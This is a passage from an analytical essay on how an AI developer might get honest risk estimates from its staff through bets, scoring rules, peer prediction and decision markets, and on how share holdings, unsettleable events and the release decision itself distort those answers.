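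People also enjoy betting on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, used the matching-probability rule to ask participants how likely they were to do well on a task. A higher answer made it more likely that their own performance, rather than a random draw, would decide whether they won. To separate the appeal of betting on themselves from real confidence, the researchers also had participants choose between bets on their performance in two different tasks, so that they were betting on themselves either way. The matching-probability rule produced answers 18% higher than this second method did. At least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence was deliberate exaggeration. In a second experiment, participants disliked bets that paid if they had done badly.

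For the people who build safeguards, the safety ticket is a bet that they did their job well. Suppose an engineer on that team is 98% sure that there will be no attack, and values money won on the safety ticket slightly more than money won in a lottery. If this premium is just over 2%, the ticket is worth more to them than a guaranteed $1,000, so their best answer is 100% and the company records zero risk. The premium in the experiment was about 18%. It may be smaller for someone whose work is only one of many defenses against an attack, but even a small premium could distort their answer.

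### What a developer could do about it

A developer could try to measure each employee's exposure and divide its effect out of the reported odds. It knows how many of its shares each employee holds, but not what else they own. It would also need to know how cautious they are and how far they expect the share price to fall after an attack. The correction is sensitive to these estimates. For an employee with logarithmic utility who owns only company shares, an answer of 17% implies a belief of 2% if they expect a 90% fall, but about 11% if they expect a 40% fall. Practice questions about dice can correct only for caution, because the dice don't affect the share price.

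Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1995 that, however the bets are designed, choices between them cannot reveal someone's probabilities if the experimenter doesn't know that person's other stakes in the outcome. According to Armantier and Treich, this remains true even if the experimenter knows exactly how the person values money and can run several experiments. The stakes can also be non-financial, as in Karni's example of a surgeon who must predict the result of an operation and has a reputation to protect.

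Random payment, which removed the hedge in Copenhagen, would not help here either. It works because the experimenter controls both sources of income, and a company can hardly choose at random whether an employee receives the bet's payout or the shares.

Paying the prize in shares is more promising. If an attack cuts the share price by 90%, the prize loses 90% of its value, but each dollar becomes ten times as valuable to an employee with logarithmic utility who owns only company shares. These effects cancel, so the employee's best answer is again 2%. But this fix is fragile, because the same employee's best answer would be 0.4% if they had sold 45% of their shares.

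The developer could instead question people who own no shares. Anthropic may have few such employees, since nearly all of them are millionaires by the estimate that Cameron cites. Contractors and outside evaluators are the most likely candidates, but they may know less about the model. Armantier and Treich point out that people with no stake in an event may have had no reason to learn about it. Pledging shares to charity doesn't clearly remove the owner's stake in the share price. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a founder who cares about the causes it will fund still loses something they value when the price falls.

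Asking about both the attack ticket and the safety ticket reveals some of these problems but not the biggest. The employee whose loyalty lowers their answer for the attack ticket to 1.5% would still answer 98% for the safety ticket, so the two answers would add up to 99.5%. An engineer who liked betting on their own safeguards might give answers that add up to more than 100%. But the employee who answers 17% for the attack ticket because of their shares would answer 83% for the safety ticket, and because those add up to exactly 100%, the analyst would have no sign that anything was wrong.

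Benoît and colleagues used a method in which the same motive applied to both options, which suggests a better comparison. The company could let employees choose between a ticket that pays if an attack uses the current model and one that pays if an attack uses its planned successor. If both attacks would damage the shares equally and feel equally disloyal to bet on, those motives cancel, and employees should pick the attack they think is more likely. The company would then learn which release its staff think is more dangerous. To get a percentage, it would need a third event that has a known probability and would hurt the employee just as much, which is hard to find.

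The case for asking staff without a bet is stronger where they hold a lot of stock. They can't then use the bet to insure their shares, although they may still want the release to go ahead. In Ouagadougou, the students on a flat fee gave noisier but less biased answers. A developer can average out noise by asking more people, but not the bias from shares, which pushes nearly everyone's answers in the same direction.

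## Events that are rare, disputed or impossible to pay out on

Even an employee with no shares or loyalties can give a misleading answer if nobody can settle the bet. The company needs an observable event, a judge to decide whether it happened, a date for that decision, and a payer who still exists on that date. The $1,000 attack ticket meets these conditions if the company survives the attack, but a ticket on human extinction does not, because nobody would be left to judge the bet or pay it.

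### Turning a worry into a question

A manager might ask, "Could this model cause a catastrophe?" Nobody can lose a bet that it could, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't show that one was impossible. To turn the question into a ticket, the company has to replace the vague words. "Catastrophe" becomes an attack that does more than $100 million of damage, and "cause" becomes "materially help". The company also has to specify whether "this model" includes copies that outsiders have stolen or modified. "Could" becomes "will, within 12 months of release", and the criteria must say whether the attack or the panel's finding has to fall within that year. If it is the finding, and investigators would need more than a year for half of all attacks, an employee who thinks an attack is 2% likely should pay only $10 for a ticket that pays $1,000.

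The new question leaves out much of what the manager was worried about. An attack that kills hundreds of people but destroys little property doesn't count, and a ticket pays the same whether an attack does $200 million of damage or wrecks a national economy. The company could capture some of what is missing by selling separate tickets for damage above $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. An employee who priced them at $20, $5 and $1 would be estimating how severe an attack might be as well as how likely one is.

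Someone also has to judge whether the criteria have been met, and sometimes that person is one of the bettors. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet about AI's economic effects. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if certain economic changes have plausibly happened by the end of 2044, "according to Bryan Caplan". Two people who trust each other can let one of them be the judge. An AI developer ruling on whether its own model had helped an attacker would have to consider the risk of lawsuits, so the $1,000 ticket relies on an outside panel.

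For rare events, a judge's false alarms can matter more than missed attacks. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if a panel finds that the model carried out an attack that year, and the panel catches every real attack but wrongly blames the model in 1% of years without one. An employee who thinks an attack is 2% likely should value the ticket at about $30. A colleague who thinks it is 0.2% likely should value it at about $12, and an analyst who read that price as a probability would overstate the colleague's estimate by a factor of six.

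*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that organisers often have to annul even professionally written forecasting questions, or face disputes over the result. Refunding the ticket price in such cases can bias risk estimates downwards, because people rarely dispute the result of a year in which nothing happened. If the panel would annul half of the cases in which an attack happened and none of the others, a ticket's chance of winning would fall from 2% to about 1% once annulled cases are excluded.

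Under the same paper's instructions for screening questions, a question should have "an answer that's not almost certainly true or false". A question about a 2% risk nearly fails that test. If one employee puts the risk of an attack in a given year at 2% and another puts it at 0.2%, the chance of a year without an attack is 98% by the first estimate and 99.8% by the second. The company would therefore learn almost nothing from such a year about which employee was right, and it would need many such questions to check their calibration.

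### Stand-in events

Staff can instead bet on a more likely event that would be an early sign of the one people fear. For loss of control, they might bet on whether an independent evaluator will confirm, within 12 months, an incident such as a model copying itself to an outside server without permission. If an employee puts the chance of such an incident at 20%, and the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe at 10%, their estimated risk of catastrophe by this route is 2%.

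The incident ticket is worth $200 to this employee. Under the matching-probability rule, with draws from the full range, reporting 10% when they believe 20% costs them $5 on average. For a rarer event, reporting 1% when they believe 2% costs them an average of only 5 cents.

But the bet tests only the 20% estimate. A colleague might also put the chance of an incident at 20% but think that only one incident in a thousand would lead to catastrophe. That colleague would pay the same $200, although their overall risk estimate is 0.02%, a hundred times lower. If the analyst multiplied both answers by 10%, the published figure would be 2% for each of them, and the 10% would be the analyst's own opinion. The multiplication also ignores catastrophes that happen without an earlier incident as warning. If the first employee sees a 1% chance of catastrophe when no incident occurs, their total is 2%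 + 80% × 1%, or 2.8%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest a way to choose stand-ins. Forecasters estimate the distant risk twice, once supposing the stand-in event happens and once supposing it doesn't. The organisers divide the difference between the two average estimates by how much the forecasters disagree within each case. A high ratio means the event would change the forecasters' estimates a lot and they broadly agree on how.

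In the paper's illustration, the stand-ins are AI's performance at software engineering by 2030 and world economic growth by 2045. Depending on how those two turn out, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%. A baseball result wouldn't change the estimates, so it would score close to zero. The two employees above would produce a low ratio for the warning incident because they disagree so much about what would follow. The developer could learn from the low ratio that they disagree, but not which of them was right.

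### Prizes nobody can collect

If a company asked its staff to bet on whether it would go bankrupt next quarter, and it did, it could hardly pay those who predicted it. Lehmann (2024) uses this example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* to show how the prospect of non-payment pushes estimates to zero. Employees gain nothing from predicting the bankruptcy, so they do best to answer as if it won't happen.

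An attack might also bankrupt the developer. If an employee thinks the chance of an attack is 2%, and that there is a 50% chance the company could not pay after one, a ticket with a $1,000 prize is worth $10 to them instead of $20. The company can fix this by depositing the prize with a bank or an insurer. No such arrangement works for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect, so an employee's best answer is zero whatever they believe.

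Paying the pessimist first avoids this problem. In 2017 Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". A third party acceptable to both men settles ambiguous cases, and the debt can pass to Yudkowsky's heir.

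To find the belief at which such a bet breaks even, let *A* be the sum paid now, *R* the repayment, *T* the number of years between them, *i* the yearly interest rate after inflation, and *p* the chance that the world ends first. The money received now is worth *A*(1 + *i*)^*T* by the end, and the average repayment is (1 − *p*)*R*. Setting them equal gives

*p* = 1 − *A*(1 + *i*)^*T*/*R*.

Over 13 years at 5%, $100 grows to about $189, so taking $100 now and repaying $200 if the world survives implies a belief of 1 − 189/200, or about 6%, that it won't. At 7%, the $100 grows to $241, and these terms are a good deal even for someone certain that the world will survive. Caplan regards the bet as mainly one that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

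Even the 6% is doubtful, because an ordinary bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 5%, he would owe $189 in 2030, less than the $200 he would owe Caplan. At 7%, Caplan's loan would be cheaper. In both cases, the cheaper choice would be the same whatever Yudkowsky believed about AI. The formula gives the pessimist's belief only when they can't borrow more elsewhere and *i* measures how much they prefer money now to money later. Yudkowsky also had a second motive, since the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world intact.

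A shorter bet depends less on interest rates. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run, the formula gives a belief of about 40% at an interest rate of 5%. As a plain loan, the bet would make sense only for someone who would otherwise have to borrow at about 19% a year or more. Colburn's acceptance is therefore much better evidence of a high estimate than Yudkowsky's, although someone who wanted publicity for the cause might also accept.

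A developer could offer its staff the same kind of bet, but would have trouble using it to measure a small risk. Suppose an employee receives $1,000 now and repays it with interest in a year if humanity survives. Someone who discounts future money at 5% a year and thinks extinction is 2% likely would agree to repay up to $1,071. Someone who discounts it at 7% and thinks extinction is impossible would agree to repay up to $1,070. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to know each employee's discount rate far more precisely than anyone could measure it. The analyst also couldn't separate AI from other causes of extinction. Caplan says he would have offered the same odds on the world ending for any reason, since he can't collect in any of those cases.

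### Paying people to predict each other

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, needs no outcome. Forecasters work in two separate groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The organisers can pay everyone the next day, even for a forecast about 2100.

The hope is that people will look for the truth if they expect others to. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how this could fail, using an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all settle on a careless zero, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious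 work, they have to do it too. This works only if they also expect careful people to reach the same answer.

An employee who knows something that colleagues don't has a reason to leave it out. The paper's model makes this easy to see. If a forecaster puts weight *α* on being right for its own sake and weight *π* on the prize, and each motive penalises squared errors, their best answer is

(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of others) / (*α* + *π*).

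An employee who believes the risk is 2%, expects colleagues to say 0.5%, and cares equally about stating their own belief and matching their colleagues' answers would report 1.25%. A bigger prize for matching would move the answer closer to 0.5%. Karger and his co-authors avoid this by assuming that each forecaster expects the others' answers to match their own best estimate on average.

The proposed remedy for private information is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey of Opus 4.6 had formed two teams of eight, that chance would be 43%. It would be close to 100% for a fact that only one or two engineers were allowed to see.

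The main test of reciprocal scoring had encouraging results. In June 2021, Karger and his co-authors asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for $100 bonuses based on what actually happened. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed for the same bonuses based on how close their forecasts came to those of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A third group received bonuses at random. On a standardised error scale, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the first group but still better than the third.

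As Lehmann points out, though, these people were predicting an expert panel, not a group like their own. They probably thought the panel was closer to the truth than they were, and the panel earned its own bonuses for being right about the facts. Two teams of employees at the same company would have neither advantage. There is some evidence that a related method works for unlikely events. Lehmann reports that Pavel Atanasov and his co-authors scored people against a combination of other people's forecasts and found that this improved accuracy on low-probability questions about as much as scoring against outcomes did.

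### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about AI risk. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They earned higher scores for predicting the others accurately, so the rewards were tied only indirectly to their own estimates of the risk.

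The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from all causes, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 1% and 6%. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument.

According to an analysis that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts were less worried about extinction. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, though that top fifth was only five people. If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting events, the lower figures deserve more weight. But the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group whose members had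 spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have just known what their friends thought.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first results, from the 38 questions with known answers. It finds no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their views on long-term risk, which is a reason for caution about using near-term events as stand-ins for distant ones. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. A participant who had perfectly predicted the superforecasters' opinion of AI progress would have earned a high reciprocal score even though that opinion was wrong.

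### Truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to encourage people to report unpopular opinions. Each employee answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether the risk of an attack is above 1%, and predicts what share of colleagues will choose each answer. Answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. Employees also earn points for accurate predictions.

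Suppose 30% of the staff answer yes, but their average prediction was 20%. Everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and everyone who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The reasoning is that an employee who has seen something worrying will suspect that others have too, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than their colleagues predict. This works only if everyone started with the same beliefs, differs only in the evidence they have seen, and expects the rest to answer honestly. The original version also needs a large group, because among 16 people one changed answer moves the share by more than six percentage points.

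Most tests of the serum have measured the effect of telling participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the rule. This approach, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method", often works. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77% when nothing depended on their answer. Those told that honesty paid said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in votes on donating to public goods. Support was 81% in a hypothetical vote, 66% when voters were told that honesty paid, and 40% in a real vote.

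In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec made no such announcement and showed participants their scores as they went along. Participants gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names, which suggests that the scoring rule itself can have some effect. A developer that relied on the announcement would be making a claim to its staff that holds only under the serum's assumptions, and many of them could check that claim.

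### When repeating the company view pays best

In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, each person reports only what they observed. The organisers use that report to estimate how likely a randomly chosen colleague is to report the same thing, and pay the person according to how well the estimate predicts the colleague's actual report. To do this, they have to know what everyone believed at the start and how the evidence would change those beliefs.

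Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and each employee runs a test that looks worrying 80% of the time if they are weak and 20% of the time if they are strong. An employee who gets a worrying result should think there is a 68% chance that a colleague also got one (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Under the quadratic rule with a $1,000 maximum, if everyone else reports honestly, this employee earns an average of $782 by reporting the worrying result and $653 by calling it reassuring.

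Now suppose the company has already said publicly that the safeguards are strong, and everyone expects everyone else to report a reassuring result. An employee who does the same earns $898 every time, because the colleague's report always matches. An employee who alone reports a worrying result earns $538, which is $360 less. The whole staff therefore makes more money by repeating the company's view than by running the tests. They don't have to arrange this in secret, because they can learn which answer to expect from a press release or a published risk report.

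In a 2014 experiment by Alice Gao and three co-authors, online workers played a simple version of peer prediction many times and soon settled on false reports that paid better than honest ones. A comparison group that received a flat fee reported more truthfully. Lehmann notes that honest reporting took no effort in this experiment, and that gaming was easy because the players could see the possible earnings and had many rounds to practise.

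Later designs try to make honest answers earn the most by paying less for agreement that could be expected from people's answers to other questions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no such design can guarantee this if people also share some information that is easier to get. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, could all go by length and grammar without reading them. Their payments depend only on how the grades agree across essays, which doesn't show whether the students judged quality or length. Employees could likewise base their answers on the company's official rating of each risk.

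The paper proposes checking a random selection of answers against a trusted evaluator and paying a flat fee for the rest. This requires fewer checks than combining checks with any of the peer-prediction rules the paper examines, because nobody has to be persuaded to break with the group. If careful work costs an employee $100 worth of effort and raises the expected reward for a checked answer from $200 to $700, the company needs to check one answer in five.

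Peer betting, in which people bet on how others will answer, also has some direct evidence behind it. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained the payments to their participants, who worked harder for accurate answers than an unpaid group, but less hard than people betting on the true outcome. In a second study, peer betting led to 10% more admissions of breaking infection-control guidance. That is encouraging for a developer whose staff may be reluctant to report bad news, but a similar method had no such effect in another experiment.

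A developer could use spot checks for questions such as whether a particular filter blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, since an outside team can spend a week trying to get past it. No evaluator can check an estimate of the chance of extinction this way. An employee could therefore study the filters carefully and report their flaws honestly, but still give the company's official figure when asked about the risk of catastrophe.

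## Answers that change the release decision and bets that reward harm

The payment rules described so far work only if the employee's answer doesn't affect the event they are betting on. But a developer that asks its staff about deployment risk presumably means to act on their answers. If a high risk estimate stops the release, nobody will find out whether it was right.

### Fourteen cents for a false answer

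Suppose a developer asks one well-placed employee for the chance of an attack, and will cancel the release if the answer is 1% or more. The developer sells the employee the $1,000 attack ticket under the random-price rule, so the answer sets the highest price the employee will pay. If the developer cancels the release, it voids the bet and refunds any money paid.

If the release goes ahead, the expected profit is still *G*(*pr* − *r*²/2), where *G* is the prize, *p* the employee's probability and *r* their answer. An honest answer of 2% would be worth 20 cents after a release, but it prevents the release, so it earns nothing. An answer of 0.9% lets the release go ahead, and the employee then expects

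$1,000 × (0.02 × 0.009 − 0.009²/2) ≈ $0.14.

Even with no shares and no manager to please, this employee would expect to earn more by understating the risk, because a bet on a cancelled release can't pay. Almost everyone would probably give up 14 cents to stop a dangerous release, and so would answer honestly anyway. But the company introduced the payment to reward honesty, and it now rewards understating the risk. A bigger prize would increase that reward in proportion.

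Other rules create a much stronger temptation because they pay nearly everyone a large sum. If the company also voids those payments, answering 0.9% instead of 2% is worth about $500 under the matching-probability rule and $980 under the quadratic rule, when each rule pays at most $1,000.

The company could pay a fixed fee whenever it cancels a release, but with the attack ticket no single fee works for every employee. The ticket is worth most to the people who see the most danger, so an employee who puts the chance of an attack at 2% can make up to 15 cents by getting the release through, while one who puts it at 0.5% can make only about 1 cent. With a 15-cent fee, the first employee would have no reason to lie, but the second would have an incentive to stop a release they think is safe.

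### Why every option needs a chance

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general version of this arrangement, the decision market, in 1999. People bet on what would follow from each option, and the organiser chooses the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that decision markets can reward false forecasts.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. Experts earn points for improving on the previous forecast for the option the company chooses. If the last expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind,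 and the expert earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment rule can make full honesty strictly best for an expert if the decision maker always follows the forecasts, with no randomness. Chen and colleagues showed that a decision market must instead give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts say. To see why, suppose other people's answers have already ruled out a release, and one employee thinks its risk is 2% while another thinks it is 20%. Nobody will observe the result, so any given answer would earn either employee the same amount. That means 2% can't be the uniquely best answer for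 one while 20% is the uniquely best answer for the other.

The company must also divide each payment by the chance that the chosen option had of being chosen. If that chance is *π*, a payment of *S* becomes *S*/*π*, so the employee expects *π* × *S*/*π* = *S* from the option, the same as if the company were certain to choose it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if each one might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry more weight.

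### A 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model

A developer could apply this by promising to release the model with a 1% chance if the answer is 1% or more, and a 99% chance if it is lower. It would multiply the bet by 100 in the first case and by about 1.01 in the second. An employee who believes the risk is 2% and says so then expects 1% × 100 × 20 cents, or 20 cents. Saying 0.9% instead would earn an expected 14 cents, which is 6 cents less.

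Those 6 cents depend on occasionally releasing a model that the staff have warned against. If the risk is 2% and an attack would do $100 million of damage, a 1% chance of release adds $20,000 of expected damage. If the risk is 50%, it adds $500,000. The developer would also have to explain to any victims that it had released the model because of a random draw.

Managers would very likely refuse to honor the commitment, and the staff would expect this. Chen and colleagues themselves call such a commitment "possibly noncredible". Once employees believe that a high answer will prevent release, they can again earn the 14 cents by answering falsely.

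A smaller chance of release would be less dangerous but would require larger payments. The ticket's prize is $100,000 at a 1% chance and would be $10 million at 0.01%. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, note that small chances make payments highly variable and expose the company to large losses. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that would pass the financial risk to someone else, but it would not reduce the risk of an attack.

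Large prizes also make employees' answers depend on their wealth again. An employee with $10,000 and logarithmic utility would pay at most about $477 for a 2% chance of $100,000, though its expected value is $2,000. The company could keep the prize at $1,000 by honouring only one in 99 bets on ordinary releases, but the advantage of honesty would then shrink from 6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent.

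Random choices are much easier to accept when a bad one does little harm. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet on whether the results of 41 published experiments would hold up. The bettors knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random. The results held up for 83% of the top group and 33% of the bottom group, so the prices were informative. Repeating an unpromising experiment wastes only some money and time. A developer could similarly choose at random between two sets of safeguards if it would be content to release the model with either.

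Randomness also solves a subtler problem, which Hanson calls *Decision Selection Bias*. A bet that is void without a release measures the chance of an attack given that the release happens, which may differ from the risk that approving it would create. Suppose an employee thinks some confidential test results are equally likely to be reassuring, implying a risk of 0.5%, or alarming, implying 3.5%, so their overall estimate is 2%. If they expect managers to release the model only after reassuring results, they should price the ticket at $5, because the bet will count only in that case. A board member who hadn't seen the results might take this price to mean that approving the release carries a 0.5% risk.

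*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares this mistake to crediting vitamin D for the good health of rich, thin people, who tend to have a lot of it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem. A developer can avoid it more easily by showing employees the test results before they bet.

### Keeping the decision out of the bet

The developer could ask for estimates only after committing to the release. Nobody could then improve their bet by changing the decision, but the answers would come too late to inform it. If the answers were alarming, managers would want to reverse the decision, and employees who foresaw this could again try to improve their bets by influencing it. Late answers are more useful for planning the next release or deciding how closely to monitor this one.

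Even monitoring and repairs can affect what people should answer. Suppose everyone knows that the company will respond to worrying answers by halving the risk. An employee who thinks the risk is 2% under the current safeguards should then value the ticket at only $10. Their honest answer would be 1%, which forecasts the risk after the company responds rather than the risk if it did nothing.

Wang and Pfeiffer propose paying people for predicting a signal that the decision maker will see regardless of its decision. The signal must be verifiable and related to how good each option is. For a developer, it might be whether an outside team can break the safeguards in a week. Suppose such a team succeeds 60% of the time against weak safeguards and 10% of the time against strong ones. An employee who thinks there is a 20% chance that the safeguards are weak should then expect the team to succeed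 with probability 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, and should pay up to $200 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if it does. The company runs the test and settles the bet even if it later cancels the release.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, software agents trained this way performed about as well as an ideal reasoner with access to all the agents' information. But real employees might be able to influence the test, for example by telling the outside team where to look. The company would also still have to judge for itself how the test result relates to an attack, as it would with any stand-in event.

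Another option is to give each person less influence. Suppose the company averages the answers of 16 employees and cancels if the average is 1% or more. An employee who believes 2%, and thinks the average of the other 15 answers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2%, does best to say 1.86%. With 100 employees, the best answer is 1.98%. But averaging can also dilute a warning. If one engineer has found a serious flaw and says 20% while everyone else says 0.5%, the average is 1.7% among 16 people but 0.7% among 100, so the larger company would go ahead with the release.

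A developer that trusts one person's judgement could ask for a recommendation instead of a probability. Chen and colleagues show how to pay for one without any random choice. For example, the company could pay the employee $1,000 if the release goes ahead without an attack, nothing if there is an attack, and $990 if it cancels the release. The employee expects $1,000 × (1 − *p*) from a release, so they should recommend it only if they think the risk is below 1%. If they think the risk is 2% but recommend release anyway, their expected loss is $10, which is 50 times the penalty for answering 0 under the random-price rule. But the company learns only whether the employee thinks the risk is above or below 1%, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to several experts.

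Competition might make it possible to use more than one forecaster. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that forecasters lose the incentive to steer the decision if one can gain only what another loses. The decision maker can then choose the option it prefers. But employees paid this way would have less reason to share what they know with each other.

Managers may also distrust the answers more than they should. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied too little on market prices when some traders were trying to manipulate those prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was attempting it. A manager who knows that the payment rule rewards low answers might therefore ignore a low answer that is honest.

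### Causing an incident or hiding one

Some employees can affect whether an attack happens. If someone holding the attack ticket raised the chance of an attack from 2% to 3% by leaving a known hole in a filter, their ticket would gain $10 in value. Someone holding the safety ticket would gain the same amount by reducing the chance of an attack by one percentage point, which is what the company wants. But they would also gain $10 by deleting logs that the panel needs, if that made the panel one percentage point less likely to find that an attack had happened.

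The random-price rule especially rewards anyone who can guarantee the outcome. They would offer the full $1,000, pay $500 on average, and make an average profit of $500.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for ways to pay forecasters without giving them a reason to cause harm. They note that the US Department of Defense considered markets on terrorist attacks and dropped the idea in 2003 after a public outcry, partly because terrorists might profit. They also worry that an employee who has bet on a late product launch might sabotage the product.

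They require that the most a forecaster can expect to earn never rises when the organiser's prospects get worse. The random-price rule fails this condition because an honest employee's expected profit, *Gp*²/2, rises with the risk. The quadratic rule partly meets it. With a $1,000 maximum, it pays an honest employee $980.40 on average at a risk of 2% and $970.90 at 3%, so they would earn less on average by making an attack slightly more likely. But they would earn $1,000 if they could make an attack certain.

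A company can fix both rules by paying each participant an extra $1,000 if there is no attack, regardless of their answer. Someone who bought the attack ticket then receives $1,000 either way, and someone who didn't has $1,000 to lose from an attack. The bonus doesn't change a risk-neutral employee's best answer, but it gives cautious employees a new stake in the outcome, which can change theirs. For example, suppose the bonus would raise an employee's wealth from $10,000 to $11,000, and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Under a rule that pays in small chances of a prize, they would do best to report a 2% risk as about 2.2%.

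Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, payments that never reward harm cost *n* times as much as an ordinary prediction market with *n* participants. An ordinary market can pay each person only for improving on the previous forecast, so its total cost need not grow with the number of people. For 16 employees, the bonuses alone would come to $16,000 in a year without an attack. Shi and colleagues think this may be practical inside an organisation, where the number of participants is limited.

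The bonus encourages employees to prevent a finding of harm by any means, including concealment. The company pays according to what the panel finds, so an employee who hides an attack keeps the $1,000. A prize for a finding of harm would instead encourage people to produce one. The company could partly offset these incentives by rewarding whoever first reports an incident.

If employees can bet on either side, they may work against each other. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. In the model, traders who bet on success work to help the project while those who bet on failure work to hinder it, and much of this effort is wasted because it cancels out.

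Manipulation by the two sides usually doesn't cancel out completely. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example with two equally cautious traders, the one who thinks the outcome is closer to 50–50 pushes harder, because the same effort moves the probability further. Suppose some effort would raise the odds of an attack by 10%. For an employee who believes the probability is 2%, that adds about 0.2 percentage points, worth $2 on a $1,000 ticket. For one who believes it is 0.5%, the effort is worth only 50 cents. Taken literally, the model implies that a two-sided market on a rare attack would make the attack more likely. But it also assumes that helping an attack is no harder or riskier than hindering one, whereas helping an attacker is a crime and stopping one is part of the job. Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how much manipulation happens.

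Bettors do manipulate outcomes where doing so is cheap and hard to punish. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) identifies this in very short-term bets on an asset's price, where bettors buy or sell the asset just before settlement to move the price in their favour.

### How much does $1,000 matter?

For most employees of a large AI developer, the $1,000 prize is too small to justify sabotage. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year makes that much in about a day, and even a 1% chance of losing a year's pay would cost them $3,000 on average. Shares are a much stronger deterrent. If an employee holds $10 million in shares and an attack would cut the price by 40%, raising the chance of an attack by one percentage point costs them $40,000 on average and adds only $10 to the value of their ticket.

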